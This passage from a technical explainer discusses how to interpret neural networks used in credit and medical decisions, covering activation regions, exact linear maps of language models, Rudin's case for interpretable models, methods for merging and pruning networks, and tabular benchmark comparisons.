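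Researchers also trace how features combine into circuits, small groups of connected units or features that perform a recognisable task. In one image classifier, Cammarata and colleagues worked out how a circuit detected curves, built a replacement by hand, and put it into the network with little loss of performance. This is strong evidence for their account of the circuit, because a wrong account would probably have made the network perform worse. But explaining how a network detects curves leaves most of the reasons for a single diagnosis unexplained.

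Sparse features are still too uncertain to give someone as reasons for a decision. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, many of them have a much clearer single meaning than individual units, and experiments show that some affect what the model does. The review also stresses that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Researchers usually name a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, which can mislead. Black, Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which such examples made a unit seem to represent one simple concept when it represented something more complex. Suppose a lender found a feature in its language model that seemed to mean "unstable employment". Before citing that in a notice to an applicant, the lender would have to check that the feature meant the same thing in ordinary applications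 and had affected the decision on this one.

### Activation regions as the unit of explanation

Black, Sharkey and colleagues argue that directions are not enough either, because their effects depend on scale. In the credit network, the first hidden layer outputs (0.4, 1.5) for the refused applicant. Halving both gives (0.2, 0.75), which has the same direction but switches off g₂, so small changes in h₂ no longer affect the score. In an image classifier, scaling up the hidden outputs for a picture of a cougar changed the answer to cheetah.

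They propose activation regions, each with its single linear formula, as the basic unit instead. There are far too many to study separately, but neighbouring regions differ by only one unit, so their formulas are usually similar, and Black, Sharkey and colleagues suggest treating a group of neighbouring regions as a feature. They tested three predictions on an image classifier and the language model GPT-2:

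- **Nearby regions should share a meaning.** Grouping inputs by activation pattern alone produced groups with mostly clear meanings, such as terms for patients in medical trials. But directions found by a standard method were also largely clear, so this result does not favour regions over directions.
- **Boundaries should be denser between pictures of different classes than within a class.** They were, by a small but statistically significant margin, and only after training. The later finding by Özkan and Hirsch about tumour records fits this pattern.
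- **When researchers scale the hidden outputs, the answer should change where boundaries are dense.** This held only in part. Answers also changed far from the original values, where there were few boundaries.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues were unsure whether the gains justified giving up directions that apply everywhere. They also left open how to extend the idea to the attention mechanism in language models.

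Later work has used regions mainly for other purposes. Muthivhi and van Zyl, for example, use the number and shape of regions to judge the quality of what an image network has learned and to detect early when training without labels is failing. Research on language models has mostly studied directions, using sparse autoencoders. The argument about scale is still a good reason to check any direction-based explanation at the values a particular person's data produce.

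### An exact linear map for a language model

Language models typically use smooth activation functions, divide by a measure of the size of their hidden values, and use attention, so their scores are not piecewise linear like those of ReLU networks. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) nevertheless obtains an exact linear formula for a single prediction. The method works because each of these operations can be written as A(x) multiplied by x, where the factor A(x) depends on the input. Golden runs the model once, fixes every factor at the value it took, and treats only the remaining x as variable.

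The Swish function, which some language models use in place of ReLU, shows the effect. It multiplies x by 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2 this factor is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. Holding the factor fixed gives the formula 0.881x, which matches the output exactly at x = 2 but not elsewhere:

| Formula | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish itself | 1.762 | 2.858 |
| Factor held fixed, 0.881x | 1.762 | 2.642 |
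| Gradient with an intercept, 1.091x − 0.420 | 1.762 | 2.852 |

The fixed-factor formula has the wrong slope even for tiny changes, because it ignores how the factor varies. A ReLU avoids this problem because its factor stays at 1 while the unit is on and at 0 while it is off. The coefficients of a local linear model therefore both reproduce the score and predict the effect of small changes, while Golden's map only reproduces the score.

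For attention, Golden holds fixed the weight the model gives to each word. Suppose a letter says "I was never evicted", and "never" matters mainly because it changes the weight the model gives to "evicted". The map leaves out that part of the effect of "never". A researcher who held different factors fixed could get another map that was just as exact for the same letter. The map therefore meets only the weakest standard of exactness, matching the output at one input.

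Golden reports that the map reproduced the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models up to Qwen 3 14B. This match follows from the algebra, as it does with OpenBox. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), used less precise arithmetic and also covered a compressed Llama 3.3 70B.

The map contains one matrix for each token, and for Llama 3.2 3B each matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Golden interprets them by extracting the few directions that account for most of each matrix and finding the words closest to those directions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and the model's prediction, "most", on the output side, but also some with no clear connection to the prompt. In a pilot test, Golden computed a matrix from a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B for "The Golden Gate"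 and applied it while the model continued "Here is a painting of the". The model then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices contain some information about meaning, but it does not show that the extracted words are the reasons for a prediction.

Golden acknowledges that the map can be very different for a nearby input, but considers this less important for language models because their inputs are whole words, with nothing in between. That is a fair reply for someone studying how a model forms a prediction, but it is less helpful to an applicant who wants to know whether removing a sentence would have changed the decision, since the new text needs a new map. The lender would learn more by running the model on the new text.

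Linear maps are easier to interpret when the inputs have names. Arcadia Science, a biology research company, has applied this kind of map to models of gene expression and of how genes relate to traits. In these models, a coefficient can refer to a particular gene, as a coefficient in the credit network refers to income.

### Use in decisions about people

B-cos networks come closest to practical use. A hospital could already use their maps to look for obvious faults, such as a diagnosis that relies on a marker at the edge of the X-ray. Before doctors rely on the maps for individual patients, the hospital should test whether the maps help radiologists catch the network's errors, just as a bank could test whether coefficients help its loan officers. Measuring how much the maps overlap with bounding boxes does not show whether they help radiologists, and regulators of medical software would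 still want evidence of the network's performance.

For text, neither sparse features nor Golden's map can yet supply the reasons for refusing a particular applicant. A lender that uses a language model in such decisions can test a proposed reason by changing the relevant facts in the application and rerunning the model. It should try several wordings, because the model may react to the phrasing instead of the fact. If removing the late rent payments barely changes the score, the lender has no good evidence that they were a principal reason for the refusal.

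## Deciding whether to keep, simplify or replace the network

A lender that keeps its ReLU network has to compute local formulas, choose reference applicants, run solvers and satisfy auditors. It could avoid much of this work with a model that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use such a model instead of building a complicated one and explaining it afterwards.

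### Rudin's argument

The central claim is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model for every possible input, it would be the same model, and the lender wouldn't need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in one case in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

Matching the predictions is not enough either. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal record vary with race and could produce the same pattern.

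People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges have to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see at once in a transparent model.

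People put up with these problems because they expect complicated models to predict better. Rudin calls this a myth for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin offers this as a hypothesis, but goes further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), where Rudin doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

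Rudin suggests two possible rules for governments. The stronger would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

### Whether exact local linear models escape it

A local linear model matches the network exactly within its region, so the claim that explanations must be wrong does not apply to it. An explanation that gives an applicant both her formula and the region where it holds is accurate.

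If the lender collects the formulas for every region, the collection equals the network everywhere. But a ReLU network can have a completely faithful explanation without being interpretable, contrary to what Rudin infers. The network that Sudjianto's team trained on FICO's home-equity data has 6,401 parameters. Writing out its 7,423 known formulas, each with 35 coefficients and an intercept, takes 267,228 numbers, not counting those needed to describe the regions. That is about forty times as many numbers as the network has parameters, and nobody could understand the network by reading them.

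Exactness removes the objection that the explanations are false, but it does little for the validation team, which has to judge the whole model. It matters less to an applicant that the whole model is unreadable. Rudin accepts this in an appendix that describes a model made of hundreds of rules, such as "refuse anyone with at least four bad past debts". The lender needs to show a refused applicant only one rule that she met, because that rule justifies the refusal whatever else is in her file.

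A local formula is less useful than such a rule. It may involve all 35 features, and it may stop applying after a small change. But a small network can sometimes be turned into rules. The credit network with three inputs approves an applicant exactly when she passes three tests:

- x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5
- 2x₂ ≤ x₁ + x₃ + 0.5
- 3.5x₂ ≤ x₁ + 2.5x₃ + 2

The refused applicant fails all three tests. The first is the easiest to explain, and it is the rule already given as a sufficient reason for her refusal. Together, the tests reproduce every decision the network could make, and a loan officer could apply them by hand. Three tests are enough because the approved applicants fill a single convex shape with three flat sides. In a network with thousands of regions, the approved applicants may fill a shape with hundreds of sides, or several separate shapes, and the list of tests would then be as unreadable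 as the list of formulas.

*No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and its title says that such models "must be explained" too. The second claim seems right for adverse action notices. If the lender switched to a logistic regression with 20 features, it would still have to choose a reference group before it could rank the reasons. But it would no longer have to account for regions, since one formula would apply to everybody.

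### Merging regions

Sudjianto and colleagues try to make the network readable by reducing the number of formulas. Their method has five steps:

1. Find the centre of each region, which is the average of its training records.
2. Link each region to the regions with the nearest centres. The number of links starts at about 1% of the number of regions and rises until every region is connected to the rest.
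3. Join linked regions whose coefficients and intercepts are most alike, and continue until a chosen number of groups remains. Try several numbers from 1 to 20.
4. Add any group with too few records, such as fewer than 30, to the nearest large group.
5. Fit a new regression to the records in each group, with a penalty on large coefficients if there are many features.

The last step changes the model. The two most similar of the five formulas in the three-input network are −3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2, which applies to the refused applicant, and 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ + 1. If the lender merged them and refitted, the new formula would probably give income (x₁) a positive weight, whereas a small rise in her income has no effect in the original network.

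Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times on each of four datasets. The table gives the average results on test data for the two yes-or-no tasks:

| Data | Network's AUC | Merged model's AUC | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 0.8002 | 0.8050 | 1.55 |
| Artificial circles | 0.9174 | 0.8720 | 9.38 |

On the FICO data, merging often left a single group, so one logistic regression covered everyone. That regression did slightly better than the network, but the gain was only about half the usual variation between runs. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep network is overcomplicated for this dataset. On the circles data, where the task is to separate an inner ring of points from an outer one, merging lowered performance by 0.045. The boundary is curved, and nine or ten straight pieces followed it less well than the network did.

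For the home loans, merging reduced 62 regions to 3 and raised the test AUC from 0.8316 to 0.8388 on a single split of the data. The largest merged region holds 85% of the loans, and its formula depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In the second region, 90% of the borrowers defaulted, and the most important factor is whether the borrower was already behind on payments. The third region consists mostly of safe loans, and its main factor is whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis.

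This division is sensible. Lenders have long split applicants into segments by hand and built a scorecard for each, as *Regularized ReLU Neural Network for Self-explanatory Credit Scoring Model* describes. But the home loans may not need segments at all. The largest group's formula reached an AUC of 0.854 when applied to every training record, while all three formulas together, each applied to its own group, reached 0.8532. The third group's formula is also suspect, because it can use 55 features and the group has only 219 records, with about 32 defaults. Its AUC of 0.987 on those training records would probably be lower on new applicants.

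The merged model still needs the original network to determine which group an applicant belongs to, so the lender can print the three formulas but can't easily explain why one of them applies to a given applicant. The formulas may also give different scores where the groups meet, so the merged score can jump as utilisation rises, even though the original score changes continuously.

The merged model is a different model from the original network, and its formulas exactly explain the decisions the lender makes with it. But if the lender keeps deciding with the original network and uses the merged formulas only in its notices, the formulas are approximations of the kind Rudin objects to, and the reasons they give can be wrong even if the two models have similar AUCs.

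### P-values for merged formulas

Sudjianto and colleagues also test whether each coefficient in a merged formula could be due to chance. For one group in the circles data, a coefficient had a p-value of 0.0003. This would normally mean that a useless feature would produce a coefficient that large only three times in 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes, but training used the outcomes to place the regions, and merging then grouped those regions by coefficients that also came from the outcomes. Searching this way tends to find groups in which a feature looks important. Similarly, testing 20 useless features at the 5% level gives a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant.

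Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) mention in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* that each home loan appears in the data several times, at different dates. Ten records of one loan contain less information than one record from each of ten loans, but the standard test treats them alike, so its p-values are too small.

A lender can deal with the first problem by training the network and merging the regions on one part of its data, then fitting and testing the formulas on the rest. To deal with the second, it should keep all the records of a loan in the same part and use standard errors that allow for repeated records.

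### Flattening and pruning

*The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020) replaces the old network with a new one that has a single hidden layer. The method turns the formula from each region that contains training data into a hidden unit, which outputs the formula's value if that is positive and zero otherwise. Logistic regression then finds the output weights. Knauth calls this flattening. The next stage, pruning, repeatedly deletes the unit with the smallest output weight and refits the remaining output weights.

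Knauth tried this on the home-loan data, starting from a network with three layers of ten units. The last column counts the numbers needed to write down each model:

| Hidden units | Accuracy | AUC | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, in three layers | 75.3% | 0.8470 | 791 |
| 201, in one layer | 76.6% | 0.8463 | 11,458 |
| 17 | 76.8% | 0.8458 | 970 |
| 3 | 76.0% | 0.8432 | 172 |
| 2 | 75.9% | 0.8426 | 115 |

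Flattening alone makes the model much larger, but it also makes every boundary between regions a single plane across the whole input space. In a deep network, the plane for a later unit shifts with the states of earlier units. Pruning then removes all but two units and lowers AUC by 0.004. The training records fall into only two of the pruned network's regions, so a validator can read both formulas and the condition that separates them.

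In the formula for the smaller region, a higher credit score increases the predicted risk of default. Knauth explains that this region contains only safe borrowers, whom the network approves. So no refused applicant in these data would get a notice based on that formula, but a validator would still be right to ask what happens to an unusual borrower who later falls in this region.

Flattening works best on networks that are larger than they need to be, because small networks don't contain enough formulas to build from. In a test on handwritten digits, it raised the average accuracy of networks with five layers of 20 units from 97.5% to 97.8%, but lowered that of networks with two layers of two units from 91.3% to 88.7%.

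### Training a sparse network

The lender can also simplify the network during training by adding a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which makes many of them exactly zero. Sudjianto and Zhang did this on the circles data and got little more than ten formulas that depended on the inputs. Networks trained on the same kind of data without the penalty had about 530 regions. *Regularized ReLU Neural Network* proposes the same approach for credit scoring and derives the reasons for adverse action notices from the resulting network.

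Unlike merging, sparse training doesn't require the lender to refit anything afterwards, so the local linear models still equal the network that makes the decisions, and the score has no jumps. But ten formulas with twenty features each are still more than most people can hold in mind. Sudjianto and Zhang give sparse ReLU networks 4 out of 4 stars for interpretability when explaining one case but only 2.5 when explaining the whole model, while logistic regression gets 4 for both. These ratings are the judgements of two people who design such models, but they fairly reflect that local linear models explain single decisions better than they explain the whole network.

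### Additive models and the FICO challenge

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so the score is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) plus a constant. The lender can print the curves, and anyone can read off how many points a given income adds to the score. The account-age network is one of these curves. GAMI-Net, one of the designs that Sudjianto and Zhang review, uses a small neural network for each curve and adds a few terms for pairs of features that act together. The explainable boosting machine is similar but uses boosted trees.

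Additive models make adverse action notices much easier to write. If the model has no pairwise terms, each feature has its own points, as on a scorecard, so the lender can directly apply the method in the official comments on Regulation B.

The drawback of an additive model is that it can't represent every pattern. The three-input network is not additive, because income matters for some applicants and not for others. An additive model trained on the network's decisions would have to give the refused applicant the same benefit from a higher income as everyone else at her income level. Adding a joint term for income and utilisation would only partly fix this, because the effect of income also depends on credit history.

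In 2018, FICO held a public competition on explaining credit models, using the home-equity data that Sudjianto's team later used. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that black boxes were no more accurate on these data, and that an additive model won one of the prizes, the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin was on the winning team and so is not a neutral source, but Sudjianto's team reached the same conclusion by simplifying a network until one logistic regression was left. However, both results come from a single dataset, and its features were already the kind that credit analysts design by hand.

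### What the benchmarks show about accuracy

Researchers can compare methods more widely on *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 tabular datasets that accepts new methods over time. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one method beats the other on a dataset, and that a random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

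*TabAbax* (2026) prints the full standings for October 2026. Except for LimiX-2, the methods below had their settings tuned and combined several versions of the model:

| Method | Kind of model | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained network | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| RealMLP | Improved neural network | 1,464 | 1,670 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,416 | 1,515 |
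| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive, with some pairs | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| NN-Torch | Conventional neural network | 1,298 | 1,249 |
| Linear | Linear or logistic regression | 1,070 | 435 |

On classification tasks such as predicting default, the additive model and the conventional network are tied, with a margin of error of about 40 points on each. Combining several versions of a model also makes it harder to interpret. With a single tuned version of each, the additive model scores 1,268 and the network 1,221. A lender with an ordinary ReLU network therefore has no general reason to expect it to predict better than an additive model.

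Rudin's stronger statement, that methods hardly differ on structured data, does not fit these results. The additive model would beat LightGBM on only about a third of the classification datasets, and LimiX-2 on about 3%. Logistic regression would beat even the conventional network on only about a fifth of them. On regression tasks, such as estimating how much a lender will lose on a defaulted loan, additive and linear models fall much further behind.

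The best methods have also improved quickly. In June 2025, RealMLP led *TabArena* with a score of 1,569, closely followed by another neural network and LightGBM. By October 2026, several pretrained networks were far ahead of all three, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that a later version of LimiX-2 ranked first of 109 entries. None of these pretrained networks existed when Rudin wrote in 2018.

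Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin. The standings also report how much of a method's error the best method on each dataset would have removed. On the classification datasets, this averages 22% for the additive model, 21% for the conventional network, 19% for LightGBM and 4% for LimiX-2. So choosing between an additive model and boosted trees usually makes a modest difference, and pretraining brings a larger gain.

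Credit data seem to leave less room for improvement. In the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, the pretrained model TabPFN-3 ranks 14 more pairs of borrowers correctly in every 1,000 than the best boosted trees do. A large bank might value that highly. But TabPFN-3 has no exact local linear model, so its accuracy isn't a reason to choose an ordinary ReLU network. A lender can usually match the ReLU network's accuracy with an additive model if clarity matters most, or exceed it with a pretrained model if accuracy does.

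Some improved networks do better than the additive model, but they may no longer have an exact formula. That depends on a network's activation functions and how it combines predictions, so the lender has to check both before relying on its benchmark score.

### The case for keeping the network

The best reason to keep a ReLU network is that it predicts better on the lender's own data and the people it assesses benefit. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites Watson and colleagues, who argue, much as London does, that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average. The review also says that simple models cannot adequately represent many real problems. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* acknowledges that deep networks and boosted trees can express more than traditional linear models with plenty of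 training data, but calls their superiority over interpretable models a myth.

The circles data show that simplifying the network can reduce accuracy. If repayment depends on combinations of features, a simpler model will refuse some people who would have repaid. The Rashomon argument gives the lender a reason to look for an accurate simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The lender can only find out by trying simple models on its own data.

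A ReLU network is also easier to defend than most opaque models, because the lender can compute exact explanations of individual decisions, and US notice rules don't require broader ones. So a well-documented network may be nearly as good for an applicant as an additive model.

The network is harder to defend to the people who have to approve it. Supervisors expect evidence that a model's logic is sound, and a validator can check twenty curves much more thoroughly than thousands of regions. Rudin sees the freedom to choose among equally accurate models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But a lender facing a complaint can abuse that freedom, and the abuse is easier to notice when the model is readable.

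On balance, a lender should have to justify using the network over a simpler model. It can't show that it needs the network if it has never tried an additive model, and trying one takes a few days of work.

### A procedure for deciding

1. **Set the margin first.** Before training, the lender decides how much accuracy it would give up for a readable model. It is clearest to state this in people, for example 20 more good applicants refused out of every 10,000, with the same share of defaults among approved loans. It sets aside its most recent loans for the final test.
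2. **Train the simple models properly.** These are a logistic regression and an additive model with a few pairs of features, with limits that stop the score from moving in directions that make no sense. They should get as much tuning as the network. Rudin points out that researchers often tune the methods they compare against badly, which makes their own look better.
3. **Compare over many splits of the data.** On FICO's data, the AUC typically varied by about 0.009 between runs, so a lead of 0.005 in one run means little. If a simple model is within the margin, the lender uses it and retires the network. On the FICO data, it would stop here with a logistic regression.
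4. **If the network wins, find out why.** Merging its regions shows which groups of applicants it treats differently, and the formulas show which features change their effect. The lender can add the missing pair or a better feature to the additive model and compare again. Even Rudin approves of using black boxes in this way, to learn what accuracy is possible.
5. **If the gap remains, shrink the network.** The lender tries a sparse network and a flattened and pruned one, and takes the smallest that stays within the margin of the original. It must then make its decisions with that smaller network, and compute every explanation from it.
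6. **Keep the full network only if all of these fail.** The lender records the comparison, as Rudin's weaker rule would require, and repeats it whenever it retrains. It also needs the means to compute exact reasons for every refusal.
7. **Treat a pretrained model as a separate decision.** If only a model like TabPFN-3 reaches the accuracy the lender wants, the exact formula is no longer available. The lender can still compute Shapley values from the model's outputs and rerun it on changed applications, but it has to test those explanations on its own applicants before it sends out a single notice.
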